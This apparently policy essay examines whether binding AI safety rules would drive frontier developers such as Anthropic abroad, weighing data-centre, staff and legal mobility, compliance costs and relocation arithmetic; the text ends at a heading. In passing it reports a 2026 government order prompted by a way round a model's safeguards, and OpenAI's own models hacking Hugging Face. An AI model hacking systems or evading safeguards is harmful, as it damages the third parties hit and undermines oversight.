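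It is less clear how much investment disappeared and how much just moved. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and investors switch five from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 95 and the United States 105, a gap of ten, although Europe lost only five and the total did not change. A comparison between regions can therefore overstate Europe's loss if the other region gained some of the deals Europe lost. Comparing Europe with several other regions reduces this problem but does not remove it.

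In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of displacement in data from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR's rollout, American investors did fewer deals in the EU and shifted towards companies closer to them. The Americans also joined more deals alongside other investors, particularly deals led by Europeans, which partly offset the fall. A revised version by Jin and colleagues emphasises that Americans became less likely to lead a deal or invest alone. Europe may therefore have lost some of the investors who choose and organise deals, as well as some money.

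It is still unclear whether the fall lasted. The transatlantic study's data ends in 2019, and the pandemic and very low interest rates then changed venture funding everywhere. European start-ups raised more than $100 billion in 2021, a record, which rules out a lasting collapse. But American funding boomed too, so the record does not show that Europe recovered its losses relative to the United States. The EU kept the GDPR even though it probably caused a loss for young European companies in its first year or so. The size of that loss is uncertain and its duration unknown.

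### What separates the two groups

The table below uses four features to compare these fields with those where governments weakened their rules. The cost of moving best distinguishes the two groups. Governments tended to weaken their rules when companies could move cheaply. Most rules survived where a company would have had to move a factory, though the EU gave out free permits as a precaution. For sales-based rules, the size of the market matters more.

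Compliance cost predicts whether strict rules survive less well than one might expect. Delaware's yearly fees are trivial for a large company, yet the state rewrote its law after a few well-known companies left. Compliance cost seems to matter mainly in combination with the cost of moving, as in the dirtiest industries, where pollution-control costs and the shift in trade were both largest. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on only eight cases, all well known and none chosen at random.

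| Field and outcome | Cost of moving | Does the rule follow the sale? | Size of the market | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax: rates fell | Very low for reported profits, high for factories | No | Varies; both large and small countries cut rates | 2.5% for a company with a 10% profit margin and a 25% tax rate |
| Labour standards: weakened, mostly in enforcement | Low for brands that buy from contractors, high for factory owners | Usually no | Varies; many of the goods are sold abroad | No reliable figure; higher where wages are a large part of costs |
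| Finance before 2008: light regulation in London | Low for a contract or transaction | Mostly no | Large | No comparable figure |
| Delaware company law: loosened in 2025 | Very low | No | About a million people | Fees close to zero for a large company; lawsuits can cost far more |
| US factory pollution: rules held, with some loss of trade | High for existing plants, lower for new ones | No | Very large | 0.4% to 0.6% on average, 1% to 1.8% in the dirtiest industries |
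| EU carbon price: held, with free permits | High for existing plants, lower for new ones | No, until the import charge that began in 2026 | Very large | No average figure; material costs rose 5% to 8% in power, cement and steel |
| Californian car standards: spread, then lost some federal backing | High, and moving does not avoid the rule | Yes | About a tenth of US car sales | No single figure; car buyers bear part of it |
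| GDPR: held and copied, with less venture funding at first | Varies, but moving does not avoid the rule | Yes | About 450 million people | No reliable average; heavier for start-ups than for large companies |

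## How easily can a frontier AI developer move?

Like most of the companies in the table, a frontier AI developer can easily move its legal registration, but not its customers or its computers, which fill buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Much of the evidence comes from what Anthropic disclosed about its business in October 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

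### Existing data centres

In August 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia equipment. A company could in principle move that equipment, but it would have to leave behind the building, the cooling and the grid connection. If the equipment has a working life of five years, six months out of use during a move would waste about $3.5 billion of its value.

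Starting again elsewhere is slow. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a data centre can open in two or three years, but that new transmission lines in rich countries take four to eight. Elon Musk's xAI got its Colossus site in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024, but it used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines to help power the site.

Anthropic would struggle to replace its computing capacity if it moved, even though developers rent much of their capacity, which ought to make leaving easier. In March 2026 it had so little to spare that it tightened limits on paying customers at busy hours, and by May it was renting from a direct competitor. It could afford to leave and keep paying the rent. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or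 $15 billion a year, until 2029 for capacity at Colossus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion in hand.

Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash. Most of the suppliers it has named, such as Amazon and Google, are American. To leave the United States, Anthropic would need these suppliers to fulfil their contracts from sites abroad or release it from them.

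Few countries outside the United States have much computing capacity to offer. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, puts the American share of the world's frontier computing power at roughly three quarters. Toma gives no source, but the research group Epoch AI found about the same share among the clusters it knew of in 2025. American companies also supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market, so a developer that moved to Europe might still rent from the same companies.

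### The next data centre

A country can lose a data centre much more easily before construction starts. In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centres because they used so much power and land. It invited applications again in July 2022 and approved projects from four operators a year later. The existing data centres stayed, but companies put many of the new ones across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which had hardly any before and now has one of the largest clusters in South-East Asia.

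The Gulf states can offer capital as well as power. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. That November xAI announced a 500-megawatt site with Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Gulf funds have bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Google announced a $15 billion data centre hub in India in 2025. In September 2026 it said it would invest €13 billion across four sites in Finland, according to *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026).

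The strongest reason to take capital flight seriously in AI is that the big developers and their suppliers have or plan sites in many countries, and could put more of their new construction abroad without closing anything at home. A country that lost a one-gigawatt site would lose at least $50 billion of investment at Huang's prices. The loss to its economy would be smaller, because much of that money would have been spent on imported chips, and a finished data centre employs few people for its size.

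It is much weaker evidence that safety rules would drive construction away. Companies choose sites mainly for power, land and speed. A duty to test a model before selling it costs the same in Ohio as in Abu Dhabi, so a developer would save nothing by moving. Limits on construction could give a developer a reason to build elsewhere, and those limits were what worried Meta's president after the US midterm elections.

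The Gulf states also need American permission to import Nvidia's best chips, which require a US export licence even though a Taiwanese company makes them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, a small fraction of what a one-gigawatt site would hold. A year later the US government issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). Those rules targeted China, but they show that the United States is willing to regulate who uses a chip as well as where it goes.

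### The model and the people who make it

The model is the easiest thing to move. A model with a trillion parameters, or weights (the numbers it learns in training), takes up two terabytes if each weight is two bytes. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could send that abroad in under half an hour. The company would still need chips to run the model on, and the government could require an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving a foreigner access to weights probably counts as releasing technology under US export rules. But in May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a rule that would have put weights on the list of controlled items.

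Researchers can follow within months if the new country gives them visas. Most EU countries offer the Blue Card, a work permit for skilled foreigners, and must decide on an application within 90 days. Many researchers in the United States have moved country before. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top group working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

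But staff can refuse to move. California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a researcher whose employer moved to Vienna could start at a rival in San Francisco the following week. Meta was reportedly offering some researchers more than $100 million in 2025, which suggests that losing even a few could hurt a developer badly.

A developer could avoid this by hiring more of its new staff abroad. Google DeepMind already has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in several European and Asian cities. Such a shift would take years, and the home government might find it hard to distinguish from ordinary growth.

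### Investors and the legal seat

If a developer moved abroad, its investors would not have to move. A fund in New York can own part of a company in Dublin as easily as one in California. Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list its shares, also trades the shares of many foreign companies.

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so they could probably win a vote to incorporate elsewhere. But the board would have to propose the move first, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors. If the founders and the board agreed, moving the incorporation to another state would take a few months at most.

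Moving the parent company abroad is harder because of American tax law. If a US company's owners still hold 80% or more of its new foreign parent, the tax authorities treat the parent as American. A company is exempt if it already has about a quarter of its staff, assets and income in the new country. Otherwise it has to merge with a foreign company worth more than a quarter as much. A developer worth $1 trillion would need a partner worth more than $250 billion, and Europe has only a handful of companies that large. The US government can also block a foreign takeover on national security grounds.

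### Which rules would a move escape?

Very few of the rules written for frontier models depend on where the developer is. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its head office is, and companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act also does not penalise developers for working in Europe, since it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

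California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses in training, and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Neither criterion requires an office in California. A court would probably require some connection with the state to enforce the law, but selling to Californians should be enough. Its whistleblower protections probably depend more on location because they concern employees, so a developer might escape some of them by moving its staff.

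New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. It would still apply to a developer with no office there if the developer offered its model to New Yorkers.

A developer that moved would therefore escape mainly the rules on buildings and employment, such as planning permission, permits for generators and labour law. It could also escape a future rule that applied only to training inside a country, such as a licence for very large training runs. This matters for safety because sales-based rules work badly for models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act mostly covers models on the EU market, so a developer could use its most powerful model in-house, outside Europe, without bringing it under the Act. SB 53 does require large developers to assess the risks of using their own models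 internally. But a government that wanted to regulate such models more strictly might have to do so where the developer works, which would make a threat to leave more effective.

### Does the Brussels effect work for AI?

Because the AI Act applies to systems sold in Europe wherever their developers are based, it could also change how developers behave outside Europe. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung made an early, detailed case for this in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published a few months before ChatGPT came out. They thought large American technology companies would probably apply parts of the Act worldwide, especially its rules for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring. Much would depend on how early in development a company had to create a separate version for Europe, since training a second model on different data costs far more than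 showing European users an extra notice on the screen.

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more doubtful that year. He expected the Act to have global effects on AI in online platforms and in products that companies sell internationally, but much less effect on software built for local use.

For frontier models, Bradford's five conditions hold to different degrees. The European market is large, but perhaps less important to AI developers than it was to Facebook, which earned a quarter of its revenue there. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If half of that came from the EU, leaving would cost the company about a sixth of its revenue. That would be a painful loss, though a company short of computers could sell some of the freed capacity to customers elsewhere.

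The EU easily meets the condition that the target of regulation be inelastic, because European users will not move to escape the Act. The EU's rules are also stricter on paper than federal law in the United States, which has no general statute on frontier models. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine model developers only from August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well the EU can enforce its rules.

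Non-divisibility, the condition that looked weakest in Facebook's case, also holds only partly for AI developers. If a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the result is as useful in Ohio as in Austria, so it would make little sense to run the test only for European customers. Releases are much easier to divide. Companies routinely block users by country, and Meta restricted the image features of Llama 3 in Europe. We should therefore expect European rules on testing and documentation to spread further than European limits on what a model may do.

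*The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), by Marco Almada and Anca Radu, argues that the Act is built like a product safety law and is poorly suited to spreading the EU's protection of fundamental rights. Countries that copied it might import its limitations too. Toma argues that the logic of the Brussels effect fails for AI because Europe lacks the chips, data centres and electricity. That seems to confuse hosting with regulating. The EU did not need to host Facebook's headquarters to regulate it, and Bradford's argument depends on European customers. But the shortages Toma describes do weaken Europe's bargaining power, because Europe would have few equally good models of its own if American developers withheld theirs. Shamir thought in June 2026, however, that other models were good enough for most current uses.

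### The June 2026 order

A developer's home government can make leaving even harder, as the United States did in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

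The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

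According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce fairly regularly sends companies private letters telling them they need a licence, for example to sell chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. An order covering all foreigners everywhere, however, was unprecedented.

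The order's legal basis was doubtful. A user who sends a question to Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights. The Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department had classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department might reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the department's authority could reach far beyond one or two developers if its view prevailed.

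Two weeks after the order, the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

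The order did not forbid Anthropic to move, but it shows that a partial move would achieve little. A reader commenting on Shamir's article pointed out that the order took effect because the company obeys American law, so putting its servers in Europe would not have helped. Even a company that moved its headquarters would depend on American chips and probably on American cloud providers. Anthropic complied, objected in public and negotiated. In Hirschman's terms, it used voice rather than exit, as he would have predicted for a company in a very large country.

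The case also does not fit well with the idea of a golden straitjacket. A government that had repeatedly promised AI companies fewer rules took a leading developer's best products off the market for almost three weeks. Any fear that Anthropic would leave did not stop it. But this was a sudden order about national security, and the government might be more cautious about a permanent law.

### Austria's invitation

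The order gave Anthropic a reason to leave, and one European government tried to take advantage. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, suggesting they explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suit this company", according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Pröll was offering predictable rules, whereas Friedman would have expected countries to compete for a company like Anthropic by promising it fewer rules.

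Pröll did not explain how Anthropic could move, and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible. Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, remarks that it was unusual for a government to make such a request in writing. Anthropic did not immediately comment. The phrase "establishment and participation" could mean anything from a larger office to a new headquarters, and the obstacles to each differ greatly. Anthropic could open an office quickly, but that would not remove it from American jurisdiction.

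Moving a developer's operations to Europe would require computing capacity that Europe does not have. Shamir blames high energy costs, slow planning and fragmented capital markets, and notes that Meta alone expected to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget. Shamir makes the more modest proposal of building data centres that American developers need to rent, so that Washington would have to weigh the harm to its own companies before cutting Europe off. That seems more realistic than bringing Anthropic to Vienna, though it would take years and the United States could still cut off access if it cared enough.

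Other European politicians wanted to depend less on American developers. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, described the order as a wake-up call, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and others urged Europe to develop its own AI systems. If European customers switched to local models, American developers would lose revenue even without moving.

### The threatened tax on foreign data centres

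At a White House press conference on 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American companies could build data centres in other countries but would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise take them all. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump had not yet told his own officials about the tax. His one example was a project in Finland, where Google has its €13 billion plan, though he did not name the company.

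Trump gave no rate or starting date for the tax and did not specify which companies would pay it or what legal authority he would use, according to Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026). Stan found that none of the White House's releases that day set out a policy. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and the Democrats had just won both houses. For now, companies have to guess whether the government will carry out its threat, much as governments have to guess about companies' threats to leave.

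The threat could still affect where companies build. A company choosing between Finland and Ohio now has to allow for a possible large tax on the Finnish site, and data centres take long enough to build that the law could change before one opens. If the tax passed, it would raise the cost of building abroad for American companies but not for foreign ones. An American developer could then avoid the tax by renting the same data centre from G42 or a Finnish company, unless the tax also covered rented capacity.

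## What do binding safety rules cost a frontier AI developer?

The present safety rules cost a frontier developer little, and it would escape few of them by moving. Writing up tests and reporting accidents takes staff and lawyers, which a company that earns $17 billion in three months can easily afford. But rules that delay or block a model could cost it billions of dollars in lost sales.

### What the law requires now

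The EU, California and New York all identify the most capable models by the computing power used to train them. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The two states set the threshold ten times as high.

The table below gives the main terms. The EU fines come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the California terms come from AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act.

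| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, keep technical documents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and a share of the regulator's costs |
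| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

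The EU asks the most of developers. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the EU's code of practice, which calls for a detailed safety framework and a separate report on how each model meets it. *Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), notes that the state laws require much less information. The Commission can now demand documents, inspect models and order a developer to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

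California's SB 53 has developers design and disclose their own safety practices, an approach that Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call "trust but verify" in their paper of that title. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A developer can therefore make the law cheaper to obey by promising less, though it must publish and justify any important change within 30 days. The law addresses catastrophes, defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It does not give the state power to stop a release.

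New York's law looks more like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the regulator does not judge whether the model is safe. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened in November and that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

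### What does it cost to comply?

There seems to be no careful public estimate of what these laws cost a frontier developer. The closest is for a federal rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024 but never finalized, which would have required developers to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. The department expected the reporting to take all the companies combined about 5,000 hours a year, or $1 million at $200 an hour.

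Winter and Bullock put the burden lower still, saying the rule would essentially have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. This understates the work, because someone would have to prepare what goes into the email. But they report that no affected company objected to the basic idea when the department asked for comments, although OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to the details.

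The better-known European estimates predate ChatGPT and concern products such as hiring software, so they don't help much with frontier models. A 2021 study for the European Commission added up the hours each duty would take, and the Commission concluded that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes technology regulation, applied a cost ratio from the same study to AI investment in general and arrived at €31 billion over five years. The researchers who did the study objected that most AI systems would not be high-risk and that many companies already did some of the required work.

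The extra cost of binding rules for a large developer is probably well below the full cost of its safety work, because it would do much of that work anyway. California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer can meet the reporting duty with the system card, the technical document that companies usually release with a new model. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, published its compliance plan before the law took effect (Wu 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*).

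Even a deliberately high estimate of compliance costs is small relative to revenue. If a developer needed 300 extra people at $500,000 each and spent another $50 million on outside testing, compliance would cost $200 million a year. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Compliance would take 0.3% of that, about half the share of revenue that American manufacturers spent on pollution control in 1991. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but a quarter's compliance costs of $50 million would account for less than a tenth of it.

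Only developers that break the rules pay penalties, and the state penalties are tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A European fine could be larger, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's revenue. Anthropic had already taken in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum fine in 2027 would be at least $1 billion. The maximum in 2026 would probably have been nearer $170 million, because the company was much smaller in 2025.

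### Would leaving pay?

In the relocation formula given earlier, a company leaves if the yearly cost it avoids (c) exceeds the yearly value of its present location (A) plus the cost of moving (M) spread over T years, or c > A + M/T.

Suppose San Francisco offers Anthropic nothing that another city could not match, so A is zero. Suppose also that the disruption of moving abroad would cost the company one month's revenue, so M is $5.7 billion, and that the company looks five years ahead. It would then leave only if moving saved it more than about $1.1 billion a year. The high guess for the annual cost of compliance is less than a fifth of that, and moving would not avoid all of it.

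M, the cost of moving, is the least certain of these numbers because nobody has moved a frontier developer. To save $200 million a year for five years, a company should spend at most $1 billion on moving, which is between five and six days of Anthropic's revenue. Moving a company of that size abroad would very likely cost more. The real c is probably a few million dollars, mainly from rules about employees, because most of the duties apply wherever the developer is based.

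Withdrawing products from Europe would not pay either. If Europe provides a sixth of Anthropic's revenue, as in the earlier example, it brings in about $11 billion a year. Even if half of that is spent running the models for European customers, the company would give up more than $5 billion to save at most $200 million.

### Licences and the cost of delay

Some proposals would make developers wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The main cost would be the sales lost while waiting. Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from about $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. Had the company been three months behind throughout, its third-quarter revenue would have been $5.4 billion lower, a loss of about $22 billion at an annual rate. If a smaller business spent less on computers, and this offset half of the loss, the remaining $11 billion would still be more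 than fifty times the high guess for compliance costs.

This estimate is also close to a worst case, because it assumes that all of Anthropic's growth came from new models and that its competitors did not have to wait. A licence that every seller needs would delay them all, so customers would have no better seller to switch to.

A licence tied to sales also gives a developer little reason to leave, because a company in Dublin would wait just as long for American approval as one in San Francisco. But the developer would have a strong reason to lobby against the licence, and might release its models later in the United States than elsewhere.

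In a 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Joshua Levine argues against such rules because of their opportunity cost, meaning what people give up by choosing one thing over another. He argues that regulation costs money to administer and reduces output in the short run, and that in the long run it keeps some products from ever appearing. He is particularly worried about requiring new approval whenever someone alters a model or uses it for a new task, because AI is spreading into so many industries. For example, a factory adapting a model to its robots would have to wait for approval, losing some of the time the robots were meant to save.

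This is a serious argument against broad licensing, but the paper offers little evidence for it. Levine notes that the seven largest American technology companies were worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and blames Europe's approach to regulation for much of the gap. But Europe also has smaller capital markets and many languages, and American companies were far ahead before the AI Act existed. Levine doesn't estimate what a safety law would cost a frontier developer. Most of the losses he describes would fall on people who would have used AI, so they are not part of c, the cost to the developer. They matter for whether a government should adopt a rule, but they don't make a developer more likely to leave.

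Winter and Bullock argue that safety doesn't have to come at the expense of innovation. They want governments to gather information and build expertise now, so they can regulate competently if it becomes necessary. They think reporting duties and whistleblower protections would barely slow companies down, and that audits would burden them somewhat more, but still not much. They also oppose licensing modelled on drug approval, because governments have a poor record of predicting how a technology will develop.

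The two sides agree more than they seem to. Levine accepts that transparency can be useful and that not all regulation halts innovation, and he objects most strongly to rules that make companies wait. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". Current state laws mostly require what Winter and Bullock recommend. They seem to be right about what these laws cost large developers, and Levine's warning applies better to stronger laws.

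### Limits on training

A limit on training inside a country is more likely to make a developer leave, because the developer could escape the limit by training elsewhere. But it would need computers there, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs at least $50 billion at the prices given earlier. With M at $50 billion and T at five years, leaving saves money once the limit costs the developer more than $10 billion a year. On the figures above, being three months behind its foreign competitors would cost about $11 billion, so leaving becomes worthwhile at a delay of roughly three months.

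The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If growth slowed to 20% a quarter, the company would have to be about six months behind before leaving became profitable. If it could cut M to $20 billion by renting computers abroad, one month would be enough. Renting is plausible, and a new data centre would keep some of its value, which also lowers M. But the calculation sets A at zero and ignores the American export licences that the company would need for its chips. A government has good reason to seek an agreement with other countries before limiting training, but it can require developers to share test results without waiting for one.

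### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm its model caused even if it had been careful. If each year carried a 1% chance of an accident causing $50 billion in damage, the expected cost would be $500 million a year. That is less than half of the $1.1 billion threshold for moving the company abroad. The yearly chance of such an accident would have to exceed about 2.2% for the expected cost to pass that threshold.

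A developer that moved abroad would still face most of this cost. Courts often apply the law of the place where the harm happened, so American victims could still sue a Dublin-based developer under American law. Collecting damages would be harder if the company had no assets in the United States, but it could hardly serve American customers without any.

Liability also differs from a delay because the damage happens with or without the rule, and without it the victims or their insurers bear the loss. If a developer left because it expected to pay $500 million a year in damages, the government would have evidence that the developer expected its models to cause harm on that scale.

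### Anthropic's letter to Newsom

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a working group how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Anthropic replied on 15 October that the state should be able to ask a court to block a model that posed a serious risk. According to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Outside auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would pay into a state-run fund so that no auditor depended financially on the company it was checking.

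The letter also backed requiring developers to be able to shut models down quickly, though Anthropic warned that a law covering only shutdowns could give false comfort. Five days later, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors, but not court orders. After its own models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, Newsom published recommendations that included a way to halt dangerous releases (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

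If a developer expects one court order every five years, and each puts it three months behind at a cost of $5.4 billion, the expected cost averages about $1.1 billion a year. That is about the threshold for moving the company abroad. Moving might free the developer from an order against internal use or further work, but not from one against selling a model to Californians.

To escape that kind of order, the developer might only have to move to another American state. It could keep its cloud suppliers, export licences and tax status, so M would be much lower. If moving the research teams to Texas cost a week's revenue, about $1.3 billion, the threshold over five years would be $260 million a year. The developer might then want to move even if it expected a three-month order only once in twenty years. California therefore has more reason than the federal government to fear that this power would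 drive developers away. But many researchers might refuse to move, and customers might think less of a company that left the state to keep working on a model its auditors considered dangerous.

The only time a frontier model was actually blocked, the damage was smaller than we would expect from these numbers. Customers were unhappy when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026. Technology leaders who wanted the order lifted wrote that it had "created market uncertainty", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the quarter that contained most of the suspension. The pause was short, and Anthropic's older models stayed on sale. Revenue might also have grown faster without the suspension, so we cannot infer from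 this case what a three-month pause would cost.

Losing a customer for good may be worse than a pause. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic went to court over a ban on government use of its technology, arguing that the ban could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). This is Anthropic's own estimate, made as a litigant, but it is thousands of times the maximum penalty for a first violation in California or New York.

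Anthropic asked for a power that could cost it a great deal, perhaps because it believes that its models are unlikely to face such an order, or that its competitors' models are more likely to. After June it also had reason to prefer a judge and a published procedure to a sudden letter from Washington. Or it may think the risks justify the power. Each of these reasons would make the company less likely to leave over the rule than the calculation implies.

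### Smaller developers

Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. Twenty extra staff at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. That is about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue, but 2% for a company with $500 million in revenue. Levine thinks the EU's data protection law similarly favoured large companies with lawyers and lobbyists.

California and New York deal with this through the $500 million threshold. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish a basic report with each model and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers. The EU has no such threshold for models with systemic risk. Its maximum fine is never below €15 million, which is more than 3% of revenue for any company that earns less than €500 million. A company that earns €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its revenue, although the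 Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

Small companies can also move more cheaply. A start-up with thirty employees and rented computers has very low moving costs (M), and its founders can choose another country before they hire anyone. If AI safety rules do drive companies away, the first to leave may be companies that the rules were not mainly aimed at.

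## What happened when AI companies threatened to leave?

No frontier AI developer is known to have moved its headquarters or research teams to escape a safety rule. We would expect this from the estimates in the last section, because moving would cost a large developer much more than the present rules do. Companies have kept products out of a country much more often. The table lists the best-known cases, including two that concerned news rather than AI. Most of the rules at issue concerned privacy, competition or charities, so these cases are only indirect evidence about safety rules.

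| Case | Rule at issue | What the company did | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in the EU, 2023 | Draft AI Act | Said it might cease operating, then said it had no plans to leave | Went on drafting the law |
| OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | GDPR | Took ChatGPT offline for four weeks, then changed it | Lifted its order once OpenAI met most of its demands |
| Meta in the EU, 2024 | GDPR | Withheld models that handle images | Clarified the rules on training data |
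| Apple in the EU, 2024 and 2026 | Digital Markets Act | Delayed AI features on phones | Kept the law; the second dispute was unresolved in October 2026 |
| Meta in the EU, 2025 | AI Act code of practice | Refused to sign | Kept the code |
| OpenAI in California, 2025 | Charity law | Reportedly discussed leaving, then promised to stay | Approved its restructuring, with conditions |
| Meta in Canada, 2023 | Online News Act | Removed news from Facebook and Instagram | Kept the law |
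| Google in Canada, 2023 | Online News Act | Threatened to remove news, then agreed to pay | Capped the payment |

### Altman's remark in London

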